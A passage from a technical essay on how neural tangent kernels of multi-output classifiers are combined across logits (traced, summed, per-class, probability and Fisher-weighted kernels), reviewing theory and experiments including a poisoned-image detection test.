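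Their theorems concern fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations, hidden layers of width n and independent random weights at initialisation. The number of inputs, the number of outputs and the depth stay fixed while n grows. With high probability over the random weights, three differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n:

- the Frobenius distance between the C by C matrix K(x, x′) and K_sum(x, x′) I, relative to the norm of K(x, x′), for any pair of inputs
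- the relative difference between the largest eigenvalues of the full kernel and its substitute on a dataset
- the difference between the predictions that kernel regression makes with each of them at a new input

Kernel regression gives the outputs that a network with a fixed kernel would reach after training to convergence under squared loss. It uses the inverse of the kernel, so the bound on predictions also requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be bounded away from zero.

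The error shrinks slowly with width, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a network a hundred times as wide. The derivation of the recursion did not use the form of the layers below the last one, which suggests that the result extends to other architectures with a wide final linear layer. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) supplies tools for this extension by computing the infinite-width kernel of a general architecture as a sum over its weight matrices.

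None of the three theorems covers eigenvectors, and a small error in a matrix can change an eigenvector a great deal if a neighbouring eigenvalue is close. For the batch of MNIST digits that Jacot and colleagues analysed, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues is less than 1% of the largest eigenvalue. A substitute kernel with an error of 1% of the largest eigenvalue would barely change the first mode, but could mix the second and third.

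The part of a full mode that runs over the outputs is even less stable. When a kernel's output factor is the identity, the C modes that share a pattern over inputs have exactly equal eigenvalues. In a finite random network, small errors separate these eigenvalues and determine which combinations of logits the solver returns. The patterns over inputs stabilize as the width grows, but these combinations depend on the random draw of the weights at any width.

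The Neural Tangents library makes the same approximation when it predicts training. *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict* states that the prediction functions use a traced kernel for every diagonal block and set the cross blocks to zero. It adds that this can improve the approximation to an infinitely wide network, where the cross blocks do vanish, but that the full kernel is the most accurate for the linearised training of a specific finite network.

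### Tests on CIFAR-10, before and after training

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the approximation on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and two kinds of residual network, ResNet18 and WideResNet-16-k, each at several widths. They computed the kernels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, few enough for the full kernel, which has 10,000 rows, to fit in memory. They did this at initialisation and at checkpoints during training, up to epoch 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

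One test compared the total size of the off-diagonal entries in the 10 by 10 matrices with the total size of the diagonal entries. Other tests compared the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the full kernel with those of its substitute. At initialisation, the results matched the theory. In wider networks, the off-diagonal entries were smaller relative to the diagonal ones, and the largest eigenvalues of the two kernels were closer. The two kernels became less similar during training.

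The recursion still holds exactly after training, but the rows of W are no longer random vectors independent of K_h, because training has fitted the rows and the features to each other. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to row i of W is the i-th entry of the residual times h(x). The entries of the residual sum to zero, so plain gradient descent without weight decay never changes the sum of the rows. The vector w̄ in the summed kernel therefore stays at its random initial value, while each per-class kernel uses a trained row.

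Whether greater width prevents the drift depends on the loss. Under squared loss, a sufficiently wide network in the lazy regime keeps its initial kernel throughout training, so the choices keep giving the same modes. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that under cross-entropy, the kernel of any finite-width network moves away from the infinite-width kernel if training continues for long enough. The network can lower the cross-entropy indefinitely by making its logits larger, so its weights need not converge.

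In regression on CIFAR-10, the predictions from the full kernel and the summed kernel converged as the width increased, even for trained networks, whose kernels had diverged. Mohamadi and colleagues do not explain why. They also found that regression was more accurate with the summed kernel than with the full one. They suggest, but did not test, that this is a "regularization-type effect", meaning that the simpler kernel might prevent some overfitting.

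Algebra offers one possible reason for the convergence. If a kernel is separable and its output factor B is invertible, regression multiplies by B once and by its inverse once, and B cancels. The prediction for each logit is then

f(x) = A(x, X) A(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X is the set of training inputs and y is the list of that logit's targets. Two separable kernels with the same A and completely different output factors give identical predictions. So if training changed mainly the output factor, the kernels would move apart and the predictions would not. Measuring the cross entries cannot settle whether this happened, because a separable kernel can have large ones. A better test would be to compute the C by C matrix K(x, x′) for several pairs of inputs and check whether the matrices are all multiples of each other.

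The cancellation also makes matching predictions weak evidence of matching modes. Two kernels can give the same predictions at the end of training but different convergence rates for the modes.

### Layers with exact formulas

For some layers, no approximation is needed. Lin derived the layerwise kernels of a one-layer Transformer trained on addition modulo 29. The model keeps a running vector, usually called the residual stream (unrelated to the residual of the loss). An attention block adds to this vector, giving q(x). A small fully connected network, the MLP, then takes q(x) as input and adds its output to the vector. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector h(x) into logits.

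The unembedding is the last linear layer of the recursion, so its kernel is (h(x) · h(x′)) I. This kernel is separable with the identity as its output factor, so every logit has the same per-class kernel. Its modes over the inputs are the principal components of the final vectors h(x), computed without subtracting their mean. An analysis of the activations alone would therefore find every pattern that this layer's kernel gives.

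The MLP's output matrix W_out multiplies a vector of hidden activations, m(x), and adds the product to the residual stream. The derivative of logit i with respect to the weight from hidden unit u to coordinate b is (W_U)ᵢ_b mᵤ(x). Multiplying two such derivatives and adding over b and u gives

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = (W_U W_Uᵀ)ᵢⱼ (m(x) · m(x′))

This kernel is also separable, but its output factor is W_U W_Uᵀ, which depends on what the network has learned. The per-class and traced kernels have the same modes, provided no row of W_U is zero. The summed kernel also has these modes, unless the rows of W_U sum to zero. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy with weight decay pushes this sum towards zero, because the loss gradient doesn't change it and the decay shrinks it at every step.

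The formula holds because only linear operations come between W_out and the logits. Lin's Transformer has no layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream by an input-dependent amount. Layer normalisation before the unembedding would make the output factor depend on the input, so the kernel would no longer be separable.

The MLP's input matrix W_in does have a nonlinearity after it. Let V = W_U W_out, so that Vᵢᵤ is the effect of hidden unit u on logit i, and let φ′ᵤ(x) be the slope of the activation function of unit u at input x. The derivative of logit i with respect to the weight from coordinate a to hidden unit u is

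Vᵢᵤ φ′ᵤ(x) qₐ(x)

To get the kernel, multiply this by the same expression for logit j and input x′, and add over u and a:

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = (q(x) · q(x′)) Σᵤ Vᵢᵤ Vⱼᵤ φ′ᵤ(x) φ′ᵤ(x′)

The slopes are inside the sum over hidden units, so the matrix over logits depends on the pair of inputs. The kernel is therefore separable only if the slopes are constant or the weights have special structure.

The last line of Lin's derivation has a different formula, which appears to be a misprint. It contains the full product V Vᵀ, which already sums over the hidden units, and then sums over them again for the slopes. The gradient Lin gives just before that line is correct and leads to the formula above. The difference matters because the printed version is separable, with V Vᵀ as its output factor.

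The correct and printed formulas can give very different kernels, even in a network with two logits and two ReLU hidden units. Let hidden unit 1 affect only logit 1 and hidden unit 2 only logit 2, both with weight 1, so that V is the identity. Let input x₁ activate only unit 1 and input x₂ only unit 2, and let q(x) have length 1 at both inputs. A ReLU has slope 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. By the correct formula, each logit's kernel has a single mode, concentrated on x₁ for logit 1 and on x₂ for logit 2. By the printed formula, both logits have the same kernel, with equal eigenvalues for x₁ and x₂, so the kernels don't show that logit 1 responds only to x₁ and logit 2 only to x₂.

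With random weights and many hidden units, the printed formula is wrong mainly in scale. The slopes are then nearly unrelated to the products VᵢᵤVⱼᵤ, so the correct sum is close to V Vᵀ times the average of φ′ᵤ(x) φ′ᵤ(x′) over the units. The printed formula uses the total instead of the average, which is 256 times as large in Lin's Transformer because it has 256 hidden units. Training can link the slopes to the weights, as in the two-unit example, and then the two formulas also differ in their modes.

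Lin's other network for modular addition, an MLP with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, follows the same pattern. The output layer's kernel is separable, with the identity as its output factor. In the input layer's kernel, the hidden units link particular inputs to particular logits.

Separable layers do not necessarily add up to a separable network. For the unembedding and W_out together, the kernel of logit c is

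h(x) · h(x′) + b_c (m(x) · m(x′))

where b_c is the squared length of row c of W_U. Suppose the unembedding's kernel has eigenvalues 3 for a pattern s and 1 for a pattern t, and the kernel m(x) · m(x′) has 1 for s and 3 for t. A logit with b_c = 0.5 then has eigenvalues of 3.5 for s and 2.5 for t, while a logit with b_c = 2 has 5 for s and 7 for t. The leading mode depends on the logit, although within each layer all the logits agree.

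If one layer's kernel is much larger than the others, the whole network's modes are close to that layer's. This happened in Lin's Transformer, where the eigenvalues of different layers differed by orders of magnitude, so Lin analysed the layers separately. In deeper Transformers, Lin finds that the kernel for each weight matrix has the same general form. It is the inner product of the activations entering the layer, multiplied by a C by C matrix that describes how the rest of the network carries a change to the logits. For most layers that matrix depends on the inputs, so the choice between per-class, summed and traced kernels can change the modes.

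## What is lost when the outputs of a trained network are combined?

After training, a classifier's logits no longer have interchangeable kernels, so each way of combining them loses different information. The trace doesn't show which logits a pattern changes. Summing the logits keeps only the shift common to all of them, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities.

### Which logit does a pattern belong to?

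Suppose two networks, one specialised and one unspecialised, each sort inputs into ten equally common classes. Let y_d be the label vector of class d, with a 1 for each input in the class and a 0 for every other input. In the specialised network, the kernel of logit c is y_c y_cᵀ, which is nonzero only when both inputs belong to class c. In the unspecialised network, all ten logits have the same kernel, (y₁y₁ᵀ + … + y₁₀y₁₀ᵀ)/10, which is nonzero whenever both inputs belong to the same class. Both networks have the traced kernel y₁y₁ᵀ + … + y₁₀y₁₀ᵀ, so we cannot tell them apart from the traced kernel alone.

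Shan and Bordelon looked for this difference in real networks and named it kernel specialisation. They start from the alignment between a kernel K and a label vector y:

a(K, y) = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The alignment is 1 if K is a multiple of yyᵀ, and 0 if K sends y to zero. Their kernel specialisation matrix takes the alignment of logit c's kernel with label d and divides it by the average over all logits:

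KSM(c, d) = a(K_c, y_d) / [(a(K₁, y_d) + … + a(K_C, y_d)) / C]

The division corrects for labels that every kernel aligns with easily, and it makes each column of the matrix average 1. The matrix for the specialised network above has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while the matrix for the unspecialised network has 1 everywhere.

Shan and Bordelon computed the matrix for a ReLU network with 500 units per layer, trained on all ten MNIST digits. The diagonal entries were higher than the others, so each logit's kernel aligned best with its own class. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the same result, but with only two classes. This test is weaker because two label vectors that add up to 1 describe the same contrast with opposite signs. It can show that a logit's kernel has larger values on one class than on the other, but not that the two logits use different contrasts.

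The formula for the input matrix of an MLP, from the previous section, suggests how specialisation arises. For a single logit c it reads

K_c(x, x′) = (q(x) · q(x′)) Σᵤ V_cᵤ² φ′ᵤ(x) φ′ᵤ(x′)

The kernel of logit c weights hidden unit u by V_cᵤ². If training connects logit c mainly to units that are active on class c, the kernel is largest for pairs of inputs from that class. In a linear network every slope φ′ is 1, so the sum over hidden units is the same for all pairs of inputs, and this layer's kernels have the same modes for every logit. Specialisation in this layer therefore needs a nonlinear activation.

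### Alignment measured on the full kernel

Shan and Bordelon argue that earlier work could not have detected specialisation, because it found only that the traced kernel aligns with all the labels. They cite *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020), but Baratin and colleagues used the full kernel, which has 1,000 rows for a batch of 100 images and ten classes. They compared it with YYᵀ, where Y is a single vector of 1,000 entries containing the one-hot labels of all 100 images.

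In VGG19, a deep convolutional network, this alignment rose during training on CIFAR-10. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the largest and average eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold. The top 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of the total. For several intermediate layers, the alignment of the layerwise kernel exceeded 0.5.

An alignment of 0.5 rules out a separable kernel. Baratin and colleagues centre the kernel and the labels before comparing them. With C balanced classes of m inputs each, a separable kernel with input factor A and output factor B has norm ‖A‖‖B‖, and the numerator of its alignment is at most m‖A‖‖B‖. The centred Y has squared length m(C − 1), so the alignment is at most 1/(C − 1), or about 0.11 for ten classes. By a similar argument, a kernel whose cross blocks are all zero has an alignment of at most 1/√C,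 or about 0.32. Random batches of 100 images are not perfectly balanced, but the imbalance is too small to raise either limit to 0.5. The kernels of those intermediate layers must therefore have had substantial cross blocks, and their modes must have depended on the logits.

The same limit may explain why Baratin and colleagues found relatively low alignment in the very top layers. They had expected alignment to increase towards the output and had no explanation for the result. The kernel of a final linear layer is (h(x) · h(x′)) I, which is separable, so its alignment with Y cannot exceed 0.11, however well the features h separate the classes.

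As a mode of the full kernel, Y raises the correct logit at every input. A kernel equal to YYᵀ has only this mode, so the network can only become more confident in all ten classes together. Its traced kernel is y₁y₁ᵀ + … + y₁₀y₁₀ᵀ, which has ten equal modes, as if the network could learn each class separately. The specialised and unspecialised networks above have the same traced kernel, although all three full kernels are quite different.

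### A model with three kernel values

*Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) models a trained classifier's kernel with three numbers. In this model, every per-class kernel has the value α for an input paired with itself, β for two inputs of the same class and γ for two inputs of different classes, with α > β > γ ≥ 0. All cross blocks are zero. The paper uses the model to explain neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the last-layer features of each class converge to a single point.

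With C classes of m inputs each, every per-class kernel is

K = (α − β) I + (β − γ)(y₁y₁ᵀ + … + y_C y_Cᵀ) + γ 11ᵀ

where 1 is the vector of ones. Three types of vector are eigenvectors of this matrix:

- The constant vector picks up all three terms, so its eigenvalue is α − β + m(β − γ) + mCγ.
- A vector that is constant within each class and sums to zero overall is a contrast between classes. The term in γ vanishes, which leaves α − β + m(β − γ). There are C − 1 independent contrasts.
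- A vector that sums to zero within every class describes differences between inputs of the same class. Only the first term remains, so the eigenvalue is α − β. There are C(m − 1) independent vectors of this type, and they form the bulk of the spectrum.

For ten classes of 100 inputs, with α = 10, β = 2 and γ = 1, the spectrum is as follows.

| Pattern over the inputs | Number of modes | Eigenvalue | Share of the total |
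|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1,108 | 11.1% |
| Contrasts between classes | 9 | 108 | 9.7% |
| Differences within classes | 990 | 8 | 79.2% |

Under squared loss with a learning rate of 1/1,108, the average error disappears in one step. Errors in the class contrasts take 45 steps to fall to 1% of their initial size, and differences within classes take 636 steps.

The nine class contrasts have the same eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue solver can return any nine perpendicular combinations of them. In this model, the second to tenth modes therefore distinguish the classes, but no single mode has to correspond to a particular class. These modes stand out more clearly with more inputs per class, because the eigenvalues of the constant and the contrasts grow with m while the bulk stays at 8. With 12 inputs per class, the eigenvalues are 140, 20 and 8, so the contrasts are only 2.5 times as large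 as the bulk instead of 13.5 times.

Seleznova and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with squared loss. They used 12 inputs per class for most measurements, and 4 for the largest networks. Both their plots of the block structure and their measurements of alignment with the labels use traced kernels. For individual pairs of logits, they plot only the norm of each block. The cross blocks generally had smaller norms than the diagonal ones, but in some settings the diagonal norms varied widely from logit to logit.

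The traced plots support the three-value pattern for the average logit but cannot confirm it for each logit. Adding 10 y_c y_cᵀ to the kernel of each logit c in the numerical example makes the network specialised, yet the average of the ten kernels still has exactly three values, now 11, 3 and 1, and its nine class contrasts all have eigenvalue 208. In the kernel of logit c, the two largest eigenvalues are about 1,424 and 792, and both modes distinguish class c from the rest, while the other eight contrasts stay at 108. Seleznova and colleagues name specialisation as a limitation of their model and suggest giving different classes different values.

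Small cross blocks can also be consistent with the finding of Mohamadi and colleagues that the 10 by 10 matrices of trained networks are very far from diagonal. Mohamadi and colleagues compared totals, and there are nine times as many cross blocks as diagonal ones. If each cross block were a quarter of the size of a diagonal block, the cross blocks would add up to more than twice the total of the diagonal blocks.

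### The combination of logits that summing keeps

In a network with a final linear layer, the summed kernel is w̄ᵀ K_h(x, x′) w̄ + h(x) · h(x′), where K_h is the kernel of the last-layer features and w̄ is the sum of the rows of the weight matrix W, divided by √C. Cross-entropy gradients leave w̄ unchanged, because the entries of a residual sum to zero. Weight decay of strength λ adds a pull of −λwᵢ on each row wᵢ. In the limit of small steps, w̄ therefore obeys

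dw̄/dt = −λ w̄, so w̄(t) = exp(−λt) w̄(0)

Neither the data nor the labels appear in this equation. Without weight decay, the earlier layers enter the summed kernel through a combination of features with random weights that training never changes. With weight decay, the first term of the kernel shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), unless K_h grows fast enough to compensate. The summed kernel then approaches h(x) · h(x′), the kernel of the last-layer features, plus a constant if the logits have biases. A researcher could find the modes of that kernel from the activations alone.

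This conclusion about the kernel is an inference from the definitions. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) tested its premise in *Neural Mechanics*. They derived the same exponential law from the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, then trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent. The sums over the rows of the last weight matrix closely followed the predicted curves. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) also finds that only weight decay shrinks such sums, and that without it they freeze at a finite value.

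How far the summed kernel gets depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.1, t = 4,000 after 40,000 steps. If K_h stays the same size, 45% of the first term then remains with a weight decay of 0.0001, 2% with 0.0005, and practically none with 0.005.

The result does not hold for Adam, the optimiser that most language models use. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so the updates to the rows generally do not sum to zero, even though the gradients still do. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured the effect in language models with 125 to 760 million parameters, whose output matrices have one row for each token in the vocabulary. Under Adam, the length of the mean of the rows was 63% to 82% of the rows' average length. When they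 gave all rows a shared scale, which makes the updates sum to zero again, this ratio was only 1% to 3%.

With Adam and a large vocabulary, the first term may therefore dominate the summed kernel instead of disappearing from it. The vector w̄ is √C times the average row, and these models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Based on Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's measurements, its squared length is about 20,000 to 34,000 times that of a typical row. The leading modes would then mostly describe changes in the overall level of the logits. The models also use the same matrix to represent input tokens, which adds further terms to the kernel.

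The summed kernel is more useful when subtracted from the traced kernel. The traced kernel equals the sum of K_v over any C perpendicular unit vectors v in logit space, and the summed kernel is the term for the direction that raises all logits equally. The difference K_tr − K_sum is therefore the traced kernel of the logits after subtracting their mean at each input. In the two-parameter network from the second section, the traced kernel is 2ssᵀ + 8ttᵀ and the summed kernel is 8ttᵀ, so the difference is 2ssᵀ, the pattern that separates the classes.

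### Testing the kernels with surrogate models

Engel and colleagues compared several kernels by how well each could imitate a trained network. For each kernel they trained a surrogate, a simple model whose logits at an input x are

W κ(x) + b

Here κ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and all N training inputs, and the C by N matrix W and the vector b are learned. Engel and colleagues trained the surrogate with cross-entropy on the same labelled data as the network. They then ranked the test inputs by the probability that each model gives to the correct class, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of inputs that both models put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

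The experiments used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and four copies of BERT-base, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Most of the kernels use cosine normalisation, which divides the kernel values so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, and some also use randomly projected gradients.

| Kernel | Normalised | Projected | ResNet18 | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
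| Traced | yes | no | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| Traced | no | no | 0.658 | 0.5 |
| Traced | yes | yes | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Summed | yes | yes | 0.407 | 0.72 |
| Last-layer features | yes | no | 0.630 | 0.52 |

Engel and colleagues tested the summed kernel only with projection, so the two projected kernels show the effect of summing most clearly. Summing instead of taking the trace lowered the correlation by 0.33 for ResNet18 and by 0.08 for BERT. The drop may be smaller for BERT because it has only two logits, so summing keeps one direction out of two, compared with one out of ten for ResNet18.

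Test accuracy did not reflect this difference. On ResNet18, the surrogates built on the traced kernel and on the projected summed kernel were both 0.30 percentage points less accurate than the network, although their correlations with it were 0.776 and 0.407. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two kernels describe the same function, and this also applies to Mohamadi and colleagues' accuracy comparisons using kernel regression.

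The ranking of the kernels depends on the surrogate's training targets. When Engel and colleagues trained the surrogates on the network's own outputs instead of the true labels, the order on ResNet18 reversed. The projected summed kernel reached 0.671, and the traced kernel fell to 0.442. On BERT the traced kernel stayed ahead, with 0.50 against 0.43. Engel and colleagues suggest that true labels work better in general because the surrogate and the network then solve the same optimisation problem. But given the reversal, the ResNet18 result, which comes from a single network, does not show that tracing is always more faithful than summing.

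### Cosine normalisation and random projection

Removing normalisation lowered the traced kernel's correlation by 0.12 on ResNet18 and by about 0.3 on BERT. On BERT, normalisation mattered more than the choice between tracing and summing. Comparing a normalised traced kernel with an unnormalised summed one would therefore mix the effect of normalisation with the effect of how the outputs are combined.

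Normalisation also changes the modes, because it removes the extra weight of inputs with large gradients. Suppose one input has a gradient of length 10, and two others share a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to the first. The unnormalised kernel has eigenvalue 100 for a mode on the first input alone and 2 for a mode that the other two share. Normalisation reduces the first eigenvalue to 1 and leaves the second at 2, so the shared mode becomes the leading one. A researcher looking for patterns common to many inputs may prefer the normalised kernel, but its eigenvalues no longer give learning speeds.

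The random projection shortens every gradient to 10,240 numbers by multiplying it by the same matrix, whose entries are Gaussian or ±1. On average, the inner products of the shortened gradients equal the original ones up to a constant factor. The typical error in a cosine similarity is at most about 1/√10,240, or 0.01. The projection lowered the correlation of the traced kernel by only 0.04 on ResNet18 and 0.01 on BERT.

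A projected summed kernel has rank at most 10,240, so at least 39,760 of its eigenvalues are zero on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. This has little effect on leading modes whose eigenvalues are well separated, but it makes the smallest modes impossible to study.

The time savings were large on a single A100 graphics processor. The table's last row is for a 21-layer convolutional network that Engel and colleagues trained on poisoned data.

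| Network | Traced | Traced, projected | Summed, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 21-layer network | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

For ResNet18 and BERT, Engel and colleagues computed the traced kernel one layer at a time, which they now consider inefficient, so the first column overstates how much computation the kernel needs. They recommend the projected traced kernel for networks with few outputs. For networks with many outputs, they think the projected summed kernel may be the only computationally feasible choice.

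### A test on poisoned data

For the poisoned network, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as one target class. The trained network assigned any test image with the square to that class. On clean test images, the traced kernel gave the surrogate the highest correlation, 0.643, against 0.554 for the projected summed kernel. On images with the square, the projected summed kernel did best, with 0.665 against 0.569 for the traced kernel and 0.418 for the projected traced kernel. Without normalisation, the traced kernel reached only 0.125. These figures come from one network and have no error bars, but they are a second case in which a summed kernel did better than a traced one.

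Engel and colleagues also used each kernel to detect poisoned test images. They flagged an image if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. With the traced and summed kernels, at least 99.9% of the flagged images were poisoned, and the method flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned images. How the logits were combined therefore made no practical difference to detection. With the kernel of the last-layer features, only 1.65% of the flagged images were poisoned.

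This failure is relevant to the inference that the summed kernel tends towards the last-layer feature kernel. If the two had become nearly identical in this network, the summed kernel should have failed too. The correlations for ResNet18, 0.407 and 0.630, also differ too much for the kernels to be nearly identical. Engel and colleagues downloaded the ResNet18 already trained and fine-tuned BERT with a version of Adam, so their experiments were not designed to test the inference, but they do suggest that the first term of the summed kernel can remain important in practice. A direct test would be to train a network by gradient descent with weight decay and compare the leading modes of K_sum(x, x′) and h(x) · h(x′) at several checkpoints.

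### Keeping a single logit

Some researchers compute the kernel of a single logit instead of combining logits. Mohamadi and colleagues trace one justification to Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), who note that if the final layer is random, the expected full kernel is the Kronecker product of an N by N kernel and the identity matrix over outputs. One logit then represents all the others on average. The argument holds for any earlier layers, so it also covers a trained network whose final layer has been replaced by a random one.

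It does not cover a network with a trained final layer, where Mohamadi and colleagues expect the sum of the logits to be the more sensible choice. One reason to doubt this is that under cross-entropy the sum of the final layer's rows receives no signal from the labels.

The kernel of a single logit can be specialised to that logit's own class. In the specialised version of the three-value model, the kernel of logit 3 has an eigenvalue of 792 for a mode that separates class 3 from the rest, and 108 for contrasts among the other classes. A researcher who computed only this kernel might conclude that the network separates class 3 much better than any other class, but the kernel of logit 7 would give the same result for class 7.

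## What changes when the kernel is built on probabilities?

A logit kernel does not account for the network's confidence. Two inputs with logit gradients of the same length have equal weight in the kernel, even if the network gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.5 on the other. In the probability kernel, the uncertain input has hundreds of times as much weight. The probability kernel also excludes any change that shifts all the logits equally, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

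### From logits to probabilities

The entries of the softmax covariance, S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, are the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, so by the chain rule

∇pᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ(x) ∇fⱼ(x)

The inner product of two probability gradients has one factor of S from each input, so the kernel block for x and x′ is S(x) K(x, x′) S(x′). If S also stands for the NC by NC block-diagonal matrix of the covariances for all N inputs, the whole probability kernel is SKS.

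For any direction u in logit space, the product uᵀSu equals

Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ)²

This is the variance of u when a class is drawn from the network's probabilities. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the variance is zero only if all entries of u are equal. S therefore removes only the common shift. Each input contributes at most C − 1 directions, so at least N of the NC eigenvalues are zero. This is why the leading logit mode in the four-input example had no counterpart in the probability kernel.

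S can also make a separable kernel inseparable. Suppose the logits do not interact, so that K(x, x′) is a number A(x, x′) times the identity. The probability kernel then has blocks A(x, x′) S(x) S(x′). If the network splits nearly all its probability between "cat" and "dog" on one image and between "car" and "truck" on another, S(x) S(x′) is almost zero, however similar the images are according to A. The modes can therefore group inputs by which classes share the probability, even though the logit kernel has no such structure. With two classes, the kernel stays separable because every S(x) is a multiple of the same matrix.

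### Confident inputs fade

For two classes, let p be the probability of the first. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, so each diagonal entry of the kernel built on p contains the factor (p(1 − p))². This factor is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and 0.000098 at p = 0.99, which is about 638 times smaller. In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) derive the same rule for any nonlinear output function, with the function's squared slope as the factor.

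Suppose 600 inputs at p = 0.99 share the same gradient of the logit difference, of length 1, and a single input at p = 0.5 has a perpendicular gradient of the same length. In the kernel of the logit difference, the 600 inputs together give an eigenvalue of 600 and the single input gives an eigenvalue of 1. In the kernel of p, these eigenvalues become 0.059 and 0.0625, so the leading mode is now the single uncertain input.

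With more classes, the total weight of an input is the trace of S, which is 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ². *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) shows that the largest eigenvalue of S is at most this trace, and that the trace is at most twice the total probability of all classes except the most likely one. If the top probability is 0.99, every eigenvalue of S is therefore at most 0.02. The probability kernel applies S twice, so the block that pairs the input with itself is at most 0.0004 times as large as in the logit kernel.

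An input has the most weight in any one direction when the network is split evenly between two classes, which gives S an eigenvalue of 0.5, the highest possible. An even split among ten classes, though flatter, gives S nine eigenvalues of 0.1. After squaring, the two-way tie has 25 times as much weight in its single direction as the ten-way tie has in any of its nine. The leading modes therefore tend to concentrate on inputs near a boundary between two classes, unless many other inputs share a gradient pattern.

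*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* tracked the trace of S for individual inputs in a small artificial dataset. For most inputs, the trace shrank as training sharpened the predictions, but it stayed large for longer on hard inputs than on easy ones. Late in training, the probability kernel of such a network therefore mostly describes the hard inputs, and it may miss a pattern that the network uses to classify thousands of easy inputs correctly. S also shrinks when a confident prediction is wrong, so inputs that the network confidently misclassifies have little weight too.

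### The Fisher-weighted kernel

The Fisher-weighted kernel applies the square root of S on each side:

S^½ K S^½

For two classes, the weight of an input is p(1 − p) instead of its square, and the ratio between the weights at p = 0.5 and p = 0.99 falls from 638 to about 25. In the example with 600 confident inputs, the shared pattern again has the larger eigenvalue, 5.94 compared with 0.25 for the lone input.

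The Fisher information matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the predicted distribution. To compute it, one draws a label for each input from the network's own probabilities, multiplies the resulting loss gradient by its transpose, and averages over labels and inputs. With labels drawn this way, the residual has mean zero and covariance S. If J is the NC by P matrix of logit gradients, the Fisher matrix is therefore

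F = JᵀSJ / N

Let G = S^½ J. The Fisher-weighted kernel is GGᵀ, and N times the Fisher matrix F is GᵀG, so the two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If v is a unit eigenvector of F with nonzero eigenvalue λ, the corresponding mode over inputs and outputs is Gv/√(Nλ). A researcher who has computed the leading eigenvectors of F can therefore get each mode with one more matrix-vector product.

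The same matrix appears in the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average cross-entropy, is the sum of two terms:

Hessian = JᵀSJ/N + (1/N) Σ (residual × second derivatives of the logit), summed over inputs and logits

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For softmax cross-entropy, it equals the Fisher matrix (Korbit and Zanon, 2026, *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*). For squared loss, the identity replaces S (Korbit, Adeoye et al., 2024, *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks*), so the Gauss-Newton matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the logit kernel, up to the factor N.

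Korbit and Zanon also split S, for each labelled input, into one part for the contrast between the correct class and a weighted average of the others, and another for differences among the wrong classes. With ten classes and a correct-class probability of 0.9, the contrast accounts for the whole trace of 0.18 if a single wrong class has the remaining 0.1. If the nine wrong classes share the 0.1 equally, the trace is 0.189. The contrast accounts for 0.1 of that, and the other 0.089 is spread over eight directions of about 0.011 each.

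Keeping only the contrast leaves one gradient per input, so the kernel is N by N. With two classes, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher-weighted kernel. Korbit and Zanon use this approximation to speed up training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached a test accuracy similar to that of the full Gauss-Newton matrix. Korbit and Zanon did not compare eigenvectors, so the leading modes may still differ.

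### Log-probabilities do not fade in the same way

Ren uses log-probabilities instead. Their derivatives with respect to the logits form the matrix I − 1pᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. At each input, this matrix subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes from each logit's change. Like S, it removes any shift common to all the logits, but it does not shrink as the network becomes confident.

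A kernel built on log-probabilities can grow in one direction, that of the favourite class's logit, as the network becomes more confident. Suppose a network with ten classes raises that logit by a small amount. If all ten probabilities are equal, the squared changes in the log-probabilities add up to 0.9 times the square of that amount. If the favourite already has a probability close to 1, its own log-probability hardly moves, but the other nine each fall by almost the full amount, and the total is about 9 times the square.

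The next table gives the weight of an input in a two-class network, relative to an input at p = 0.5 with the same logit gradients. For kernels with two outputs, the table gives the sum of the two outputs' weights.

| Probability of the favoured class | Logit | Log-probability | Fisher-weighted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
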